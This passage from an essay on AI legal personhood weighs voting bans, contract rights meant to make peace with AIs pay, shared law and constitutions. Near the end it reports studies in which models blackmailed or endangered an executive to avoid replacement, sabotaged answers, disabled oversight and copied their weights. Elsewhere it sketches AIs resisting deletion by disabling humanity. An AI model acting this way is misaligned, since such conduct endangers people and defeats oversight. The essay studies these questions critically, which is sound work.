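Brakel distinguishes this "thick" personhood, which includes votes and free speech, from the "thin" kind that companies have. His argument about copies mostly concerns the thick kind. He warns that thin personhood would allow a company to set up an AI as a separate legal person, have it take risks the company wouldn't take itself, and let it fail when something went wrong. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, similarly points out that making a self-driving car pay for a crash is an empty formality if the car owns nothing.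 A legislature could require every AI person to carry insurance, but it might be simpler to make the manufacturer carry it.

Brakel cites a June 2026 poll by Center Square and Noble Predictive Insights in which 77 per cent of registered voters wanted people always to treat AI as a tool under human control. Only 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for "legal rights or personhood". That option covers everything from signing a contract to full citizenship, so the poll doesn't measure how many voters would let AI systems sign contracts but not become citizens.

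The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* objects that the bans have no expiry date and no procedure for review as the science changes. It cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. It proposes that a ban lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that legislators be required to review it if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.

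It makes sense to review the declaration that AI is non-sentient, because it is a factual claim that may turn out to be false. But the case against giving votes to instant copies doesn't depend on that claim, since conscious copies could outnumber the townspeople just as easily. An automatic expiry date is also risky for the townspeople, because the ban would need another vote in ten years, when AI companies, or the machines themselves, might have far more influence over legislators.

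AI Frontiers would prefer narrower laws, such as a ban only on AI voting. It also identifies a large gap in the existing bans, which don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. The company upstream would keep all its rights even if machines made all its decisions. Ohio's bill would close part of this gap by keeping AI systems out of leadership positions, although a company could appoint a human director who signed whatever the machines gave him.

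Even a ban without gaps would only deny rights to machines, so the townspeople would still need rights of their own. The ban would also depend on courts that could enforce it. It might slow machines in accumulating wealth and influence, but a machine that could already defeat the police could take the dam without legal personhood.

### Making peace pay better than conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that denying rights to AIs makes violent conflict more likely. They focus mainly on AIs of roughly human-level power that can predict what people will do and have goals that conflict with people's. Humans can switch off a much weaker system, while a much stronger one could defeat humanity whatever the law said. Between these extremes, both sides could do each other serious damage.

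Salib and Goldstein reason as follows:

1. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. The company that owns it may delete or retrain it at will, and the police and courts will support the company.
2. The company has a reason to do this if the AI's goals are even partly wrong. A system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent.
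3. An AI can't achieve its goals after the company deletes it, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable anyone who would help the company, which could mean all of humanity.
4. Humans can foresee this, so they have even more reason to strike first.

A company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit, while everybody shares the risk that the AI will retaliate. Even a farmer who has never used the AI could be a target.

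Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein propose to escape this prisoner's dilemma by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. People could then sell computing power to an AI and buy a cancer cure from it, and an attack by either side would end all future trade.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. Each pair gives the humans' result first and the AIs' second. For humans, attacking means shutting the AIs down or reprogramming them.

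| What happens | Under today's law | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3, 3 | 8, 8 |
| Only humans attack | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Only AIs attack | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Both attack | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Under today's law, a side that attacks gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. With trade, a side that expects peace does better by staying peaceful, which gets it 8 instead of 4. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Trade makes a stable peace possible in this example but doesn't guarantee it.

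We can calculate how much trust peace requires. Suppose trade adds *g* points to each side's result from peace, and a side thinks the other will keep the peace with probability *p*. Keeping the peace then gives it (3 + *g*) × *p* on average, and attacking gives it 4*p* + (1 − *p*). Peace is better if *p* is greater than 1 ÷ *g*. In the table, *g* is 5, so each side must think the other is more than 20 per cent likely to keep the peace. If *g* were 2, the threshold would be 50 per cent. If *g* were below 1, attacking would always be better.

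#### Why contracts and not some other right

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring a right not to be shut down as AIs became more capable. They also think rights of this kind are roughly zero-sum. A peace treaty between humans and AIs wouldn't work either, because if one side destroyed the other, the destroyed side couldn't sue. Ordinary sales, by contrast, are small enough for a court to handle, and both sides gain from each one.

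Threatening to punish AIs won't deter them if they already expect people to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein argue that once an AI owns something, a court can take it away. Brakel doubts that fining an AI would have the same effect as fining a person. AI Frontiers suggests that a judge could cut off a lawbreaking AI's access to computing power, which it would need for almost any goal. This punishment seems more promising, provided the AI hasn't hidden copies of itself on computers abroad.

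Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably wouldn't need political rights, so their proposal could coexist with a ban on AI voting. But the proposal conflicts directly with the Ohio and Missouri bills and with the existing bans, which broadly stop AI from holding rights.

### If humans have little left to sell

Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to answer the objection that machines might eventually do everything better and more cheaply than people, so that nothing people sold would be worth buying. The principle explains why someone can profit from trading with a person who is worse at everything.

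Suppose that in one hour a machine can design 100 engine parts or survey 10 fields, while the farmer can design one part or survey one field. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to survey a field it could design ten parts, while the farmer could design only one. If the machine gives him five parts for each field he surveys, it ends up with five more parts per field than if it did the survey itself, and he gets five times as many parts as he would by designing them himself.

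This doesn't guarantee that five parts will buy enough food. The example also assumes a fixed number of machines. If the company could run more machines on the energy that keeps the farmer alive, it would compare what he sells with what those machines would produce in his place. Peace would benefit the company only as long as his work was worth more than everything the machines could produce with his land and energy.

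Salib and Goldstein claim only that useful trade may last much longer than most people expect, and they admit that very powerful systems might need nothing from humans. The prospect of trade ending could undermine peace even while trade is still profitable. If humans can see that trade will soon be worthless to the machines, they have a reason to shut the machines down while they still can. The machines, expecting this, have a reason to strike even earlier.

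Machines that could own property could drive up land prices and taxes until the farmers had to sell, without attacking anyone. AI Frontiers warns that AIs could use legal rights to accumulate wealth and political power at everyone else's expense, although it notes that a sufficiently powerful AI might do this without them.

*Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) also recommends granting AIs rights for the sake of human safety, even if people aren't convinced that AIs have moral status. It proposes that, once a system poses a great enough strategic risk, people should accept limits on coercing it, deleting it and using it merely as a tool. It argues that this would reduce the risk of conflict with systems that can threaten or bargain, given that nobody can reliably predict or control them.

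These protections depend on a promise that humans might break, as do the ones that Salib and Goldstein think would fail. They could still help if breaking the promise were difficult, for example because a court or an independent inspector had to approve any deletion. But they might also reward threatening behaviour. If people treated a system better once it became threatening, its copies and successors would have a reason to be threatening too. Contract rights have less of this drawback, because a harmless AI can also sell things.

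### A law that machines need themselves

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson advised people to worry less about whether future machines would share their values and more about whether humans and machines would share a law. He compared living among far more capable machines to retiring to another country. A retiree has few skills to offer and needs the locals to respect her property, but not to share her opinions. Hanson argued that if machines used the same law among themselves as they used with humans, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

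Legal protection has an advantage over relying on trade because it doesn't require a retiree to be useful. If a court let one machine seize the farmer's land, other machines might worry about their own property. Salib and Goldstein suggest that even when the parties are free to ignore the law, it can serve as a "Schelling point", an obvious option that people settle on when they can't be sure what others will do. A machine trying to rob the farmer might need help from others, and it would have reason to expect most of them to keep obeying the existing rules.

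However, this works only if there are many machines with different interests. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker. It wouldn't need courts to settle disputes between its copies, so it would have no reason of its own to preserve the courts.

Powerful groups can also uphold a law among themselves while denying its protection to everyone else. American courts enforced contracts between settlers in the same years that the government took the Black Hills from the Sioux. The settlers had little reason to fear being next, because everyone could tell the two groups apart. Machines could distinguish themselves from humans at least as easily.

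People might be safer if their property were hard to separate from property owned by AI systems. Suppose a town's pension fund and AI systems held the same kind of ordinary shares in thousands of companies. Cancelling the fund's shares would alarm other shareholders. A farmer's field is a much easier target, because nobody else's wealth depends on his deed.

#### Whether human law would stay sovereign

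Chesterman doubts that human law could constrain a true superintelligence. Licences, fines and liability depend on a state that can compel obedience, but a superintelligence might predict and block any attempt to limit it, or manipulate officials into doing what it wanted. He thinks the question may eventually be whether AI systems "will recognize us", rather than whether we recognize them under law.

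He sets out four approaches that states could take in the meantime:

- They could reserve legal personality for humans and their collective institutions.
- They could make it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines.
- They could let machines act on behalf of humans in limited areas, such as trading or logistics, but never in their own name.
- They could agree on an international charter, so that no country disrupted the system by granting or refusing recognition on its own.

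All of these need a state strong enough to enforce them, so by Chesterman's reasoning none would hold against a superintelligence that already existed. Only the criminal ban is meant to prevent such a machine from existing. Chesterman warns that a ban might drive development underground or abroad, and that its scope is hard to define.

He also takes some comfort from history, in which the circle of legal persons has widened slowly and rarely shrunk. But it has shrunk for some people, such as German Jews in the 1930s, who lost their rights under a government they couldn't resist. So the long trend offers little reassurance to people who expect to become the weaker party.

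### One constitution or two

Some machines might qualify as citizens as well as owners. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) think a machine could be a person without having feelings, and in *Artificial Persons* they consider how a state could include persons so different from humans. They reject simply giving machines the same rights as humans, because political philosophy has always assumed some facts about people that wouldn't be true of machines.

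One condition is rough equality of power. Rawls thought justice was possible and necessary among beings who needed to cooperate and none of whom could dominate the rest. People are roughly equal in this sense because anyone can be attacked in her sleep, and even the strongest person can't be in two places at once. A machine, however, could split into many agents and survive indefinitely. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods don't need to live in a city, and ask whether the same might be true of artificial persons.

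This is a serious problem for the townspeople, but it concerns the machines' motives rather than their duties. Even after the machines stopped needing fair cooperation, they could still be capable of it and could still owe it to humans. A rich man has no selfish reason to deal fairly with a beggar he will never meet again, but cheating the beggar would still be wrong.

Rawls also asked people to choose principles as if they didn't know their own position in society, which requires them to consider life from every position. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that an artificial person might have no inner life for us to imagine, whereas a machine trained on vast amounts of human writing might understand our position quite well. In negotiations over the valley, the machines might therefore know what the townspeople could accept, while the townspeople could only guess what the machines would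 accept.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or live as two peoples with separate ones, as nations do. They don't choose between the two, and each would leave unenhanced humans vulnerable in a different way.

If unenhanced humans and machines shared one constitution, the machines could outvote the humans unless some matters were exempt from majority vote. Under separate constitutions, humans could run their own affairs, but their safety would depend on a treaty with a more powerful party. They would also lose the protection Hanson hoped for, which relies on machines and humans sharing the same law. Machines with their own courts and registries could break the treaty without unsettling the law they used among themselves.

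A mixed arrangement might work better. Humans and machines could have separate voting systems for local matters but share the same property law, so that an attack on the farmer's deed would still threaten machines that own property. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the possibility of separate principles of justice with "points of constitutional contact" between them, and property law would be a good candidate.

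### Building machines that want people protected

All these arrangements are meant to give machines an outside reason to leave people alone. Engineers could instead build machines whose own goals include letting humans keep their homes and their share of resources. If it worked, this would protect the farmer even when he had nothing to sell and no court could help him.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be permissible to create digital minds that reliably support human privileges. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it can be acceptable to design artificial persons who enjoy serving people, since they would be doing what they most wanted. But Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

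Bales's objection is much stronger against a mind that wanted only to clean the townspeople's houses than against one that pursued its own interests but wouldn't drive people from their homes. The house-cleaning mind would have its whole life arranged for someone else's benefit, while the other would be more like a well-brought-up child. Parents try hard to make their children unwilling to steal, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the children servants.

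A machine's disposition to uphold a very unequal bargain is harder to judge. Suppose humans kept half the dam's output while millions of conscious minds went short of energy, and engineers had made those minds content with this. Their contentment would be poor evidence that the bargain was fair. Engineers could more easily defend making machines loyal only to protections that humans could justify to those machines, such as a ban on killing and a secure minimum to live on.

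#### An instruction is not yet a disposition

In September 2026, according to the education technology magazine *THE Journal*, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

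The code would help if the danger came from a machine that had escaped its owner. It would help less if the owner wanted the valley's land, because an obedient machine would help evict the farmer. To protect him, the machine would also have to refuse some instructions from the people in charge of it, which would make it harder to control.

Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model acquires the disposition its developers want. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect apples and avoid monsters in a simple game. The AI could also pick up shields, which were useful because there were many monsters. When the researchers put it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed.

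During training, humans can correct or delete a model that mistreats people. The model might therefore learn to respect human rights, or it might only learn to avoid provoking those who can delete it. It would behave the same way in either case until humans lost that power, which is when they would most need the respect to be real.

### How current models weigh human lives

Researchers have begun to test what language models already value. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models many pairs of possible outcomes and asked which they preferred. The researchers calculated the set of values that best explained each model's choices. Larger models chose more consistently, so a single set of values explained their choices better.

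Mazeika and colleagues used these values to work out how a model would trade one good for another. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of some other AIs above that of certain people. Nobody had deliberately trained it to rank people this way.

These figures are alarming, but they don't show that GPT-4o would let ten people die. The researchers inferred the exchange rates from many hypothetical choices between two outcomes, and someone who thinks all lives are equal has no good way to say so when the only answers are A and B. The model might also have been repeating patterns from its training data, such as what people write about different countries, without being disposed to act on them. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, so the exact numbers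 are little evidence about the models people use now.

In a later test, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model. The executive was then trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought help. Most of the models canceled it at least some of the time.

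The researchers acknowledged this scenario was extremely contrived. It gave the model a motive, an opportunity and few alternatives, so it can't show how often a model would endanger people in ordinary use. The models might also have identified the executive as fictional.

That last explanation is less comforting given a result from a related scenario, in which models could blackmail the executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with under 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it thought it was in a test. At least for that model, suspecting a test apparently went with better behaviour, so an examiner who failed to convince it that the situation was real would have underestimated the risk.

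Other evidence concerns models' own survival rather than human lives. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. Some models put subtle mistakes in their answers, tried to disable their oversight mechanisms, or copied what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another computer.

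Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe language models as good at analysing moral questions but "deeply inconstant" in practice. This is a reason for caution about the figures for GPT-4o, since a preference that changes with the wording of the question may not be much of a preference. But it also makes a model's good dispositions harder to rely on. If a machine respected the townspeople's interests in most conversations but failed to in a few, they could still lose the valley, especially if it made millions of decisions a day.

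The best test for the valley would measure whether a model keeps protecting people when it believes that it could gain by harming them, that nobody is watching, and that no human could stop it. Researchers can simulate this situation, but a capable model may recognize the simulation. Even if a model passed, the company upstream could retrain it the following week, and the farmer's safety would depend on whether anyone could prevent that retraining.
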